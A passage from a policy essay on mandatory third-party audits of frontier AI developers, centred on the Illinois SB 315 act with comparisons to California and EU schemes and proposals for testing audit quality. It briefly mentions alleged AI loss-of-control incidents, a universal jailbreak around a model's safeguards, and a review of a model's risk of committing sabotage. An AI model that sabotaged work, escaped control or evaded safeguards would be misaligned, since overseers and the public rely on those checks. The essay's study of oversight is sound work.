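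But the reforms don't need hundreds of firms. A state with five developers and three audit firms could still pay auditors from a common fund and assign them from a list. It would have too few firms to show statistically that the reforms worked, but the auditors would still be independent of the developers. Gujarat's yearly assignments might suit frontier AI badly, since an auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

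Repeat visits are easiest to adapt to AI audits when the evidence is preserved. A second auditor can reread release approvals or compare the tested model with the released one, if the developer keeps the logs and the old versions. Rechecking how staff responded to an alert is harder, because the response is over by the time the second auditor arrives.

The effect of penalties in Gujarat may not carry over to AI developers at all. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's power, and the worst polluters cleaned up. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois Act is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest developer it covers. Developers might still fear bad publicity or lawsuits, but the Gujarat trial didn't test the effect of either.

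Research on Section 404 audits suggests a partial substitute for measuring harm. Rice and Weber could judge past audits because companies later corrected their accounts. Similarly, when an AI incident is traced to a broken safeguard, researchers could check whether an auditor had approved that safeguard. This method would miss any fault that hadn't yet caused an incident.

### Failures attract more attention

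Hood and colleagues criticized Power for choosing cases by their outcome, and the same criticism applies to most lists of failed audits. Newspapers and campaign groups examined PwC's report on Facebook closely because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If an assessment had led a company to fix a leak before anyone exploited it, there would have been no scandal, and the report would probably have drawn little public attention. Similarly, the Gujarat researchers studied a system that everyone involved already thought was broken, so its error rates may be much worse than those of other audit systems.

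The evidence is somewhat biased in the other direction, toward reforms that worked. Researchers can run a trial only where a regulator lets them in, and a regulator that welcomes scrutiny is probably more willing than most to fix the problems they find. Journals may also prefer studies of successful reforms to studies of reforms that made no difference.

The California study suffers less from the first problem because it chose its inspections for having been randomly selected, not because of a scandal. It is also the only one of the five cases in which the existing regime did well. A single case can't show that quiet successes are common. But to find out how often mandatory audits fail, critics would have to list the mandates first and then look up the results, and none of the critics of the Illinois law has done that.

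## Reading an audit mandate clause by clause

The audit schemes in Gujarat, New York City and the FTC's settlements went wrong largely because of their rules on who chose the auditor, wrote the criteria and enforced the result. Anyone judging a new mandate can look for such rules before the first audit. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that its framework and audit duties follow a year later.

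The table covers the main clauses of the text the Illinois General Assembly enacted. Its last column refers to the claims that a mandate makes today's methods the standard (2), that better methods replace them too slowly (3), that audits leave the risk unchanged (4), and that the result is worse than no mandate or a later one (5).

| Clause | What it fixes | Who can change it | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
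| Definitions: 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue | Which companies need an audit | The legislature | Supports 2 and 3, for coverage only |
| 10(a): a framework on ten subjects | The subjects, but not the promises | The legislature for the subjects, the developer for the promises | Supports 4 |
| 10(b): reasons for material changes within 30 days | A public record of changes | The legislature | Weakens 4 |
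| 10(d): a yearly audit of compliance with Section 10 | How often auditors check, and what | The legislature | Supports 4 |
| 10(d): "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | No particular method | Auditors through their practice, courts through their rulings | Weakens 2 and 3 |
| 10(d): competence and financial ties | Minimum conditions for an auditor whom the developer chooses | The legislature | Supports 4 |
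| 10(d)(1): access | A right to materials, with limits on notes and copies | The legislature, and the developer for the limits | Mixed for 4 |
| 10(d)(2): contents of the report | Findings, controls, methods and names | The legislature | Weakens 4 |
| 10(d)(4) and 10(g): publication | What officials and the public can read | The legislature, and the developer for the redactions | Supports 4 and 5 |
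| 15(g): yearly report from 2029 | A regular occasion to propose changes | The agency proposes, the legislature decides | Weakens 3 |
| 17: federal equivalents | Any substitute must also include audits | The legislature | Supports 2, for audits as such |
| 18(d): fees | Money to administer the Act | The agency estimates the amount | Weakens 4 and 5 |
| 25: penalties | Fines for skipping the audit or breaking the framework | The legislature | Mixed for 4 |

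### What the auditor has to check

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models inside the company. But it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one, so a promise to consider outside testing case by case would be enough.

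The penalties encourage this kind of vagueness. Under Section 25, which the Illinois General Assembly left unchanged after the Senate vote, the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so each definite promise exposes the developer to a fine that a vague one would avoid. A developer that materially weakens its promises has to publish and justify the change, which lets outsiders see it, but they won't learn about promises the developer decided not to make.

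Section 10(f) might extend the audit beyond the framework. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit arguably covers those statements because it covers all of Section 10. If a developer tested its model without useful tools and then told the public that the model posed little hacking risk, an auditor could ask whether that claim was misleading. But the clause exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can read the duty narrowly.

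### Which standards the auditor follows

The Act's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" names no edition, publisher or test, so nobody has to repeal anything when a better method appears. The Act therefore does well on the first check for claim 2, which looks for anything that locks in the audit method. Of the seven ways a mandate can lock in a method, the Act uses none of the five that work through statutes, rules, guidance or safe harbours.

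In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is an established term for the profession's rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules don't cover tests for dangerous capabilities, but an accounting firm could argue that the phrase refers to its profession's methods, including the kind of attestation that Google and Facebook bought. A specialist firm with a new technique would have more trouble showing that the technique is generally accepted. Its safest course would be to use the new technique as well as the customary one, and doing both is more expensive.

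If a poor custom took hold, no official could easily correct it. The state's emergency management agency administers the Act but has no express power under it to set audit standards. The agency could publish advice, but auditors would be free to ignore it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, so a firm that once hired a knowledgeable contractor might qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

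On paper, these rules are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat, because Illinois has no certificate, time limit or licence for auditors. Section 25 also applies only to developers, so an auditor that signs a careless report risks its reputation and perhaps an ordinary lawsuit, but no penalty under the Act.

The ban on result-based fees also does not remove an auditor's wish to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has one of the best reputations in the field, and a commercial firm with more to lose would probably feel the pressure more strongly.

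### What the auditor can see and keep

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. A determined auditor could probably use this to insist on logs and test records. But the clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, and the auditor and the developer may disagree about what is necessary.

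The developer may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or keep materials, and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. It has good reason to, since an auditor's laptop containing its security plans would be a target for thieves. But an auditor without notes can't easily show how it reached its opinion, and a second auditor can't retrace its steps.

California, by contrast, will require auditors who check compliance with its laws to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but not the logs and old model versions that a repeat audit would need. Illinois could have protected secrets and still allowed a later check by having auditors leave their working papers in a sealed archive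 at the developer's offices.

### What officials and the public can read

The Act's best protection against empty audits is its list of what a report must contain. The auditor must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must also explain the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers could distinguish an audit that only covered policies from one that compared the tested model with the released one.

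But the developer controls what reaches those readers. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it publishes its own summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. A developer could plausibly redact the description of the methods on security grounds, leaving readers without the information they need to judge the opinion.

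Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, and nothing in Section 10 entitles them to an unredacted one. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex's summary. The Illinois Act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit.

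The Act also doesn't require anyone to read the audits, although the agency and the Attorney General must review reports of safety incidents. Developers don't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, whereas platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act. Funding should be less of an obstacle than it was in New York City, though, because large developers have to cover the agency's expenses in administering the Act.

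### The numbers in the Act

Claims 2 and 3 apply better to the Act's numerical thresholds than to its audit methods. The Act's definitions set the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million, and only the legislature can change them.

The computing threshold is more likely than the revenue threshold to become outdated. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, and better techniques halve the requirement every year. By 2028 a developer could produce the same ability with 0.75 × 10^26 operations, and it would fall outside the Act if it trained no larger model. The revenue threshold would exclude a small company even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

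Legislators knew of a more flexible approach. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the sponsor replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department to meet opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and lets the European Commission change that threshold without amending the Act.

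A critic could therefore call the Illinois thresholds avoidable lock-in, since the problem was foreseeable and a remedy was available. But an outdated threshold affects which companies need an audit, not how good the audits are.

### How Illinois can change its mind

From 1 January 2029, the agency must report to the legislature and the governor every year and recommend any changes to the Act. The first report may come too early to include much about audits. A developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hires one in the autumn of 2028 might not receive the auditor's report until 2029. The agency is more likely to have a full round of audits to draw on for its January 2030 report.

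The legislature can act quickly when it agrees. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the House passed the bill 110–0, without amendments, on 27 May, 16 days after Edly-Allen filed its main text. That speed is encouraging for anyone worried about claim 3, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported this bill, and an amendment that made audits harder to pass might get less support.

Section 17 also lets a developer comply with the Illinois Act by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document, if it is roughly as strict and requires independent third-party audits. When he signed the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

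This condition stops a weak federal law from displacing the Illinois audit, but it could also stop a better system from doing so. If Congress paid government inspectors to work inside each developer year-round, developers would still have to buy an Illinois audit unless those inspectors counted as third-party auditors. The Act therefore commits Illinois more firmly to third-party auditing than to any particular way of doing it.

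### Detailed or open criteria

The drafting dilemma is that detailed criteria invite lock-in, while open criteria invite ritual. Illinois chose open criteria and so accepted the second risk.

Legislators can ease the dilemma because some criteria become outdated much faster than others. A rule requiring auditors to confirm that the released model is the one the developer tested would still make sense in ten years, but a rule naming a specific capability test probably wouldn't. Legislators are therefore fairly safe being detailed about documents and controls while leaving capability tests open. They can also tighten rules on who appoints the auditor or who may read its report without locking in anything likely to become obsolete, because those rules don't describe an audit method.

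A law can also require definite promises without dictating them. For each danger, it could make the developer state which test result would stop a release, how it would know that the test had stopped working, and when it would next review the test. An auditor could check all of this, and the statute wouldn't name a single test. But developers could set targets they were sure to meet, so someone would still have to judge the targets. The main proposals differ in whom they trust with that job:

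| Approach | Who sets the criteria | How they change | Is an outside check compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers, and auditors through their customs | When either changes its practice | Yes |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Legislators and a state agency, for auditors | The agency can revise its own criteria | No |
| California's expert recommendations | The state sets standards and licensed verifiers turn them into tests | Verifiers can change tests without changing the standards | Yes, if the legislature agrees |
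| The EU's code of practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the Commission | Periodic review | Outside model tests for signatories, with exceptions |
| A standards board | The board | The board revises them | Only if a law requires it |
| Assurance levels with an overseer | Researchers at first, then the overseer | The overseer could revise them | Only if a law requires it |

### California's rules for auditors

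SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone in California from auditing an AI company's compliance with state law without first registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq's summary, auditors also may not review their own earlier work, and anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Illinois has neither of these conflict-of-interest rules.

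*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation. An applicant tells the agency which benchmarks and methods it would use, and the agency decides whether to designate it. The agency must regularly revise its criteria as technology and best practice change, and can withdraw a designation. This answers the lock-in objection well, because the criteria are published on a website that one agency controls.

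The mandate answers the checkbox objection less well than the lock-in objection. Where practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept earlier reports that meet its requirements. Mondaq expects this to save money for companies already audited under general schemes such as ISO 42001 or SOC 2. But it also favours the checks that audit firms already sell, which mostly concern documents and controls.

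A clause on lawsuits carries a further risk. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the clause makes the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard relevant to the case, though not decisive. It doesn't mention the audit's result. A sensible judge would ask about the result too, but Edelman and colleagues found that judges often treated the existence of a procedure as evidence of compliance, and California's clause now gives them a statutory reason to start with whether an audit took place.

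An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a permanent commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding ones for the best performers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gave the work to an existing agency, which avoids the delay of creating a new body but means the agency has to divide its resources between AI audits and its other duties.

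Newsom's executive order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's own deadline. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the registry. If California meets these deadlines, developers will have an official list of auditors a month before the Illinois duty begins.

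Developers in Illinois may start to treat a place on that list as proof of "demonstrated competence", even though California's criteria concern California's laws. That would help keep out unqualified firms. It could also bring California's criteria into Illinois without Illinois deciding to adopt them, much as credit ratings spread from one regulator to the next.

### What California's experts recommended

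CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order also asked officials to consult outside experts on stronger measures, including whether independent monitors should work inside AI labs. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Its main proposal is that the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and independent verifiers would check them throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

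Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise, and that the experts want the state to consider assigning verifiers itself.

This proposal is the most complete answer to the dilemma so far. The state would set the goal, which should last, while verifiers could replace their tests as often as needed. The proposal also addresses several weaknesses of the Illinois Act, including the developer's choice of auditor and the redacted copy for officials. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for a similar system in which governments set outcomes and licensed private regulators compete to achieve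 them.

Competition between verifiers could undermine the system, however. Two verifiers could write a hard test and an easy test for the same standard, and a developer free to choose would be tempted by the easy one. Assigning verifiers to developers would prevent this, but the state only has to consider doing so, and it would weaken the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The state would also need staff who could recognise an easy test.

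The experts suggest funding CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would discourage thorough audits, because a developer that bought a more thorough one would owe a larger surcharge. A levy based on revenue could raise the same money without this effect.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who was elected to succeed Newsom, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. CalMatters does not quote him making a similar promise about audits.

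### The EU's revisable code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but it doesn't specify the tests. It leaves those details to a voluntary code, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to convince the Commission another way.

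Because the code isn't legislation, the Commission's AI Office can have it reviewed without reopening the Act. It is easier to update than a statute, but may still be too slow to update if it named individual tests. The first version took more than nine months of consultation and was finished more than two months after the legal deadline, while SWE-bench Pro went from recommended to withdrawn in about five months. The code addresses this by describing what good evaluations should achieve and mostly leaving the choice of test to the developer, so there is the same risk as in Illinois that compliance becomes a ritual.

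Signatories to the code must bring in independent outside evaluators, whose evaluations examine the models more closely than the Illinois audit does. Developers may skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception answers the complaint that no auditors exist, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard. Unlike the Illinois law, the code doesn't require a yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its framework.

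### A standards board, assurance levels and an overseer

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would write audit methods and keep revising them, as similar bodies do in accounting and in safety-critical industries such as aviation. They argue that publishing more audit standards can do harm by producing many inconsistent standards that nobody follows.

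A board could remedy lock-in by ordering every auditor to switch to a new standard on the same day, an option Illinois lacks. But a board may not use its power to revise standards, as the American accounting board's two-decade delay over confirmations showed. A frontier AI board would also have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for developers or auditors. A fixed timetable for reviews and some members without industry ties would help, though both would make the board slower or more expensive.

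Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level in an audit report should reduce false assurance among readers. A legislature could require the second level now and a higher one once it becomes feasible, without naming a specific test.

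An audit's level describes the auditor's access and effort, and neither guarantees that the auditor will find more. In AuditBench, for example, tools that relied on deep access gave disappointing results. Customers might still treat a high level as a safety grade. Developers might also stop at whatever level the law requires, which is a problem if legislators are slow to raise it.

Someone must also check that an audit's level is justified, so the paper recommends an overseer of audit quality. An overseer for frontier AI might have only five or ten reports a year and could repeat part of every audit, whereas one for American company audits has to sample from thousands. Overseeing each audit would be expensive, because the overseer would need the same scarce skills and secure access as the auditors. That expense may be hard to justify for Illinois alone, but several states could share an overseer.

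### How much of the objection survives in Illinois

The lock-in half of the objection is mostly wrong about audit methods, because the Act doesn't fix a method and auditors can add better ones without permission. A weaker version remains plausible, in which the first few audit firms settle on a routine, courts come to regard it as normal, and no official has the power to order a change. The agency's yearly report could reveal this, but only the legislature could correct it. Lock-in is a more serious worry for the thresholds and for the requirement that any federal substitute include audits.

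Most of the checkbox half of the objection still holds. The developer writes the promises, chooses the auditor, limits the auditor's notes and redacts the report before officials see it. Public frameworks and the required account of the auditor's methods will make an empty audit easier to spot, if someone checks and the developer hasn't redacted the relevant pages.

The Act offers less support for the critics' claim 5, that a weak audit is worse than none. A clean audit opinion does not give a developer immunity or relax its other duties. The developer must still report critical incidents within 72 hours, send the agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and leave employees free to report dangers to the state. A weak audit would replace those checks only if officials chose to rely on it.

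Whether Illinois should have passed its mandate later is a closer question. By waiting a year or two, it could have borrowed California's criteria for auditors and perhaps its licensing system. But the clauses that leave the most room for box-ticking cover the choice of auditor and the state's access to the report, and the legislature already had the Gujarat trial and California's vetoed bill as models for writing both differently.

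## What evidence would confirm or refute the objection for frontier AI

The text of the Illinois Act shows where audits could go wrong, but whether they do will depend on how auditors and developers behave from 2028. Critics and supporters would learn more from the results if they agreed beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise, after three years of clean reports, critics can claim proof that the auditors are lenient and supporters can claim proof that the developers are safe.

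Checks 15 to 17 cover claim 1, so this table starts with claim 2. The dates are based on the assumption that the first Illinois reports will appear in late 2028 or in 2029.

| Claim | Indicator | Confirms the claim | Refutes the claim | Data source | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overlap between auditors' procedures | Overlap rises well above its level in voluntary reviews, and auditors drop better methods to fit in | Auditors keep using different procedures and officials accept them | Methods sections of the reports | 2030 |
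| 3 | Lag between a method's known failure and its removal from audit criteria | Auditors still rely on it two audits later | Auditors have replaced it by the next audit | The reports, and dated research on the method | 2030 |
| 4 | Seeded faults found | 9 or fewer of 30 | 21 or more of 30 | Blind trials that developers agree to | 2027, in voluntary audits |
| 4 | Agreement under re-performance | A second auditor often finds serious faults that the first missed | A second auditor seldom does | Repeat audits with the same access | 2029 |
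| 4 | Material findings, and the share fixed | Findings fall while outside testers keep finding faults | Findings lead to repairs that an outsider confirms | Reports and follow-up tests | 2029 |
| 4 | Definite promises in frameworks | They disappear after audits | They stay or increase | Archived frameworks | 2029 |
| 5 | Incidents at developers with clean opinions, and officials' other checks | Officials relax after clean opinions and miss faults they would have caught | Officials keep checking, and audits add repairs | Incident reports and agency records | 2030 |

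The thresholds are judgements, and both sides could choose others before the results come in. For seeded faults, 21 of 30 is the lowest score whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above a 50% detection rate, and 9 of 30 is the highest whose interval lies entirely below it.

### Do the audits all start to look alike?

If a mandate turns one method into the standard, auditors' reports should grow more alike. The Act requires each report to explain its methods, so a researcher could list the procedures in each and count how many any two reports share. If one auditor used 20 procedures and another used 16, with 12 in common, they used 24 different procedures between them, and the overlap is 12 of 24, or 50%. A rise to 90% within three years would suggest that auditors had settled on a routine.

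Comparing the wording of the reports is quicker but less reliable. Software that looks for copied text would flag every report with the same legal headings, which are harmless, and miss two auditors who describe the same interview in different words.

Overlap can also rise because two developers hired the same firm or because a better method spread, and some overlap would exist without any mandate. In early 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, according to METR's own posts, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. One evaluator working at four companies will produce similar findings and text, so a critic in 2030 would have to show that Illinois reports resemble each other more than voluntary ones did. The critic should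 also find at least one auditor who gave up a better method.

### How long do failed methods stay in use?

Testing claim 3 requires a record of when public evidence showed that a method had failed and when auditors stopped relying on it. If researchers show in June 2028 that models can cheat on a test, auditors have a fair chance to replace it in their 2029 audits. If they still rely on it in 2030, the profession is lagging behind the research.

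The average completed lag is misleading because it leaves out lags that haven't ended. If auditors dropped three failed methods after 4, 6 and 8 months but still use two others after 30 months, that average is only 6 months. A fast replacement can also be a bad sign, because a developer may have persuaded its auditor to drop a test that its models were failing. The record should therefore include what replaced each method and whether the new one is harder to pass.

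OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an early example of a short lag. It describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests. But these were its own tests, and it didn't need an auditor or a regulator to agree. General standards change more slowly. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the US standards institute NIST published its framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and is still updating it. That is only weak evidence of lock-in, since a general framework can stay useful much longer than a test.

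### What a falling number of findings means

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Illinois auditors report 12 material faults in 2028 and 4 in 2030. The reports alone would not show whether developers improved or auditors found a smaller share of the faults. If the auditors found 80% of the faults in both years, the true number fell from 15 to 5. But if there were still 15 faults in 2030, the auditors' detection rate fell from 80% to about 27%.

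Auditors have a reason to become more lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. If auditors report fewer faults over time, the developers may have improved or the auditors may have become more lenient. A researcher can separate these explanations by planting faults every year and measuring the share that auditors find, since real improvement at the developers wouldn't lower that share.

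The share of findings that developers fix can also be misleading. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. A tally should therefore separate fixes reported by the developer from fixes confirmed by someone else.

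The number of faults an audit appears to find also depends on when auditors record them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole, but if auditors then leave the repaired faults out of their reports, an audit that worked well will look as if it found nothing. Auditors could avoid this by logging each fault on the day they tell the developer. METR (2026) handled a similar problem openly when Anthropic revised a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, publishing its reviews of both versions with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

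### Planting faults and repeating audits

A seeded fault in a governance audit might be a test report for the wrong version of a model, a release approval without a signature, or a monitoring alert that nobody followed up. Blind exercises on models already use planted misbehaviour. The developer would plant the faults in copied records or in an isolated copy of its monitoring system, because nobody should switch off a real safeguard for a trial. A few people would keep a list of the planted faults and show it to the auditor before the report is final, so that none appears in a public document. The trial should also include records with nothing wrong, because an auditor who objects to everything would find every planted fault.

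The result can overstate how well audits normally work, because a developer that designs the faults can plant obvious ones to get a good score, and auditors who know that a trial is under way may work harder than usual. An overall detection rate can also hide the distinction that matters most for claim 4, between policy–practice decoupling (broken promises) and means–ends decoupling (flaws in the policy itself, such as a hacking test that gives the model no useful tools). If a trial plants 15 faults of each kind, an auditor who finds 13 of the broken promises and 2 of the policy flaws has found 50% overall, despite missing nearly all the policy flaws.

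In a re-performance, a second auditor examines the same matter with the same access, as engineers did when they repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly every opinion is clean. Suppose two auditors each check 18 cases and each object to two, but they object to only one in common. They agree in 16 of the 18 cases, or 89%. If each had picked two cases at random, they would have agreed about 80% of the time anyway. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

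kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two auditors is about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Only one of the three cases that worried either auditor worried both.

Two auditors who learned the same method will tend to miss the same things, so even perfect agreement between them can't replace testing them with seeded faults. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it can come from a vague promise rather than poor auditing.

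The Illinois Act doesn't require or fund either test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund and publish independent analysis of audit quality, which could cover both. Developers would still have to cooperate. Because Illinois doesn't require them to keep all the evidence an auditor saw, the second auditor would need to arrive within weeks of the first or work alongside the first.

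### Promises and incidents

Two readers could test whether frameworks become vaguer once auditors check them by counting the promises that specify both an action and when the developer will take it, without knowing which version is newer. They should report both the number and the share of such promises, because a framework that goes from 24 out of 40 to 27 out of 60 has more of them even though their share has fallen from 60% to 45%. A developer may have a good reason to drop a promise, such as a test that no longer works. It can also pad the count with trivial promises, so readers should look separately at those that could delay a release.

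The baseline must predate the audits. California already requires developers to publish their frameworks, so anyone can archive the 2026 and 2027 versions. From 2028, the explanations that Illinois requires for material changes will help readers tell whether a change corrects a framework or weakens it.

Incidents at developers with clean audit opinions seem like the most direct evidence, but there may be too few of them. Suppose audits have no effect, and each of six developers has a 10% chance per year of a serious incident caused by a safeguard that an auditor had approved. The chance of no such incident in three years is then about 15%. If audits instead halve the risk, it is about 40%. Three years without an incident would therefore be only about 2.6 times as likely if audits halved the risk as if they did nothing.

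Less serious incidents are more common. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Eighty cases would be enough to look for patterns, though these are allegations against one company. Incident counts also make developers with good monitoring look worse, because they notice and report more incidents than developers that don't look. An incident should count against an audit only if the audit covered the safeguard that failed and the auditor had approved it.

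Officials' behaviour is as informative as the incidents for claim 5. The Illinois agency could record how often it asks questions or seeks further evidence after a clean opinion and after an adverse one. Developers could also record how many hours their safety researchers spend on the audit, which would quantify NetChoice's claim that audits take resources from research.

The comparison with a later mandate needs evidence from before 2028. If voluntary auditors find a much larger share of seeded faults at the end of 2027 than at the start of that year, audit methods are improving without a legal duty, and waiting has some value. If nobody has measured that share by then, critics will find it harder to argue that delay lets methods mature.

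### How little 18 reports can prove

Annual audits of six developers would produce 18 reports in three years. Suppose an excellent second auditor checks all 18 and finds no serious fault that the first auditor missed. If a share m of all reports missed a serious fault, the chance that none of these 18 did would be (1 − m)¹⁸. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 15%, so at 95% confidence, as many as 15% of reports could still miss a serious fault.

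This is the optimistic version because it treats the reports as independent, whereas a firm that audits the same developer three times will probably repeat its mistakes. There may also have been few faults to find.

For seeded faults, the usual 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share found, n is the number planted and z is 1.96. All of the results below are illustrative.

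| Result | What it still allows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No missed fault in 18 independent reports | Up to 15% of reports miss a fault |
| The same, but each developer's three reports count as one case | Up to 39% |
| The same, but only 4 of the 18 reports had a fault to find | Auditors miss up to 53% of faults |
| Auditors find 15 of 30 seeded faults | A detection rate from 33% to 67% |
| Auditors find 48 of 96 seeded faults | A detection rate from 40% to 60% |

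With the earlier assumptions of a 20% initial chance of a fault and a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean opinion would be about 16% at the bottom of the 33% to 67% range and 8% at the top. A regulator that inspects developers whose chance of a fault is above 10% couldn't tell whether to inspect.

Still, researchers can plant 96 faults, 16 per developer, within a year or two, while Illinois would take about a decade to produce the 59 flawless reports needed to bring the possible miss rate below 5%. Planting faults is therefore the quickest way to get a useful answer, although faults of the same kind at the same developer aren't fully independent either.

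### Why Illinois can't be compared with California

California and New York, whose laws resemble the Illinois Act but don't require audits, can't serve as a control group because the same developers fall under all three laws. OpenAI doesn't have separate safeguards for Illinois and California. If an Illinois auditor makes it repair a faulty monitor, Californians benefit too, and the two states will look identical even though the audit worked.

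A better comparison is between one developer's audited and unaudited commitments. The Illinois auditor checks Section 10, which includes the framework, but not the duty to report incidents or the company's voluntary pledges on other subjects. Suppose outside researchers find that a developer kept 70% of its commitments in both groups before 2028, and afterwards kept 90% of the audited ones and 75% of the others. The audited group would have improved by 15 percentage points more than the unaudited group, a rough estimate of the audit's effect.

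That estimate is too low if the audit makes the whole company more careful, because the unaudited commitments improve too. It is too high if the company moves people from unaudited work to audited work. If the unaudited commitments had fallen to 60%, for example, the gap in improvement would have been 30 points, even though the average across the two equal groups would have risen by only 5. Researchers should report both changes as well as the difference between them.

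Researchers could also compare developers' practices before and after 2028, because the audit is the main thing Illinois will add to the existing state laws. But developers may improve their practices in 2027 because they know an auditor is coming, and other things are changing at the same time. For example, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If practices improve in 2027, the Illinois audits will seem to have achieved less than they would have alone.

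A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2029, for example, will face its first audit in 2030, when its larger rivals will already have had two. If its practices change in 2030 and theirs don't, the audit is a plausible cause, though growing companies change for many other reasons.

### Voluntary reviews since 2025

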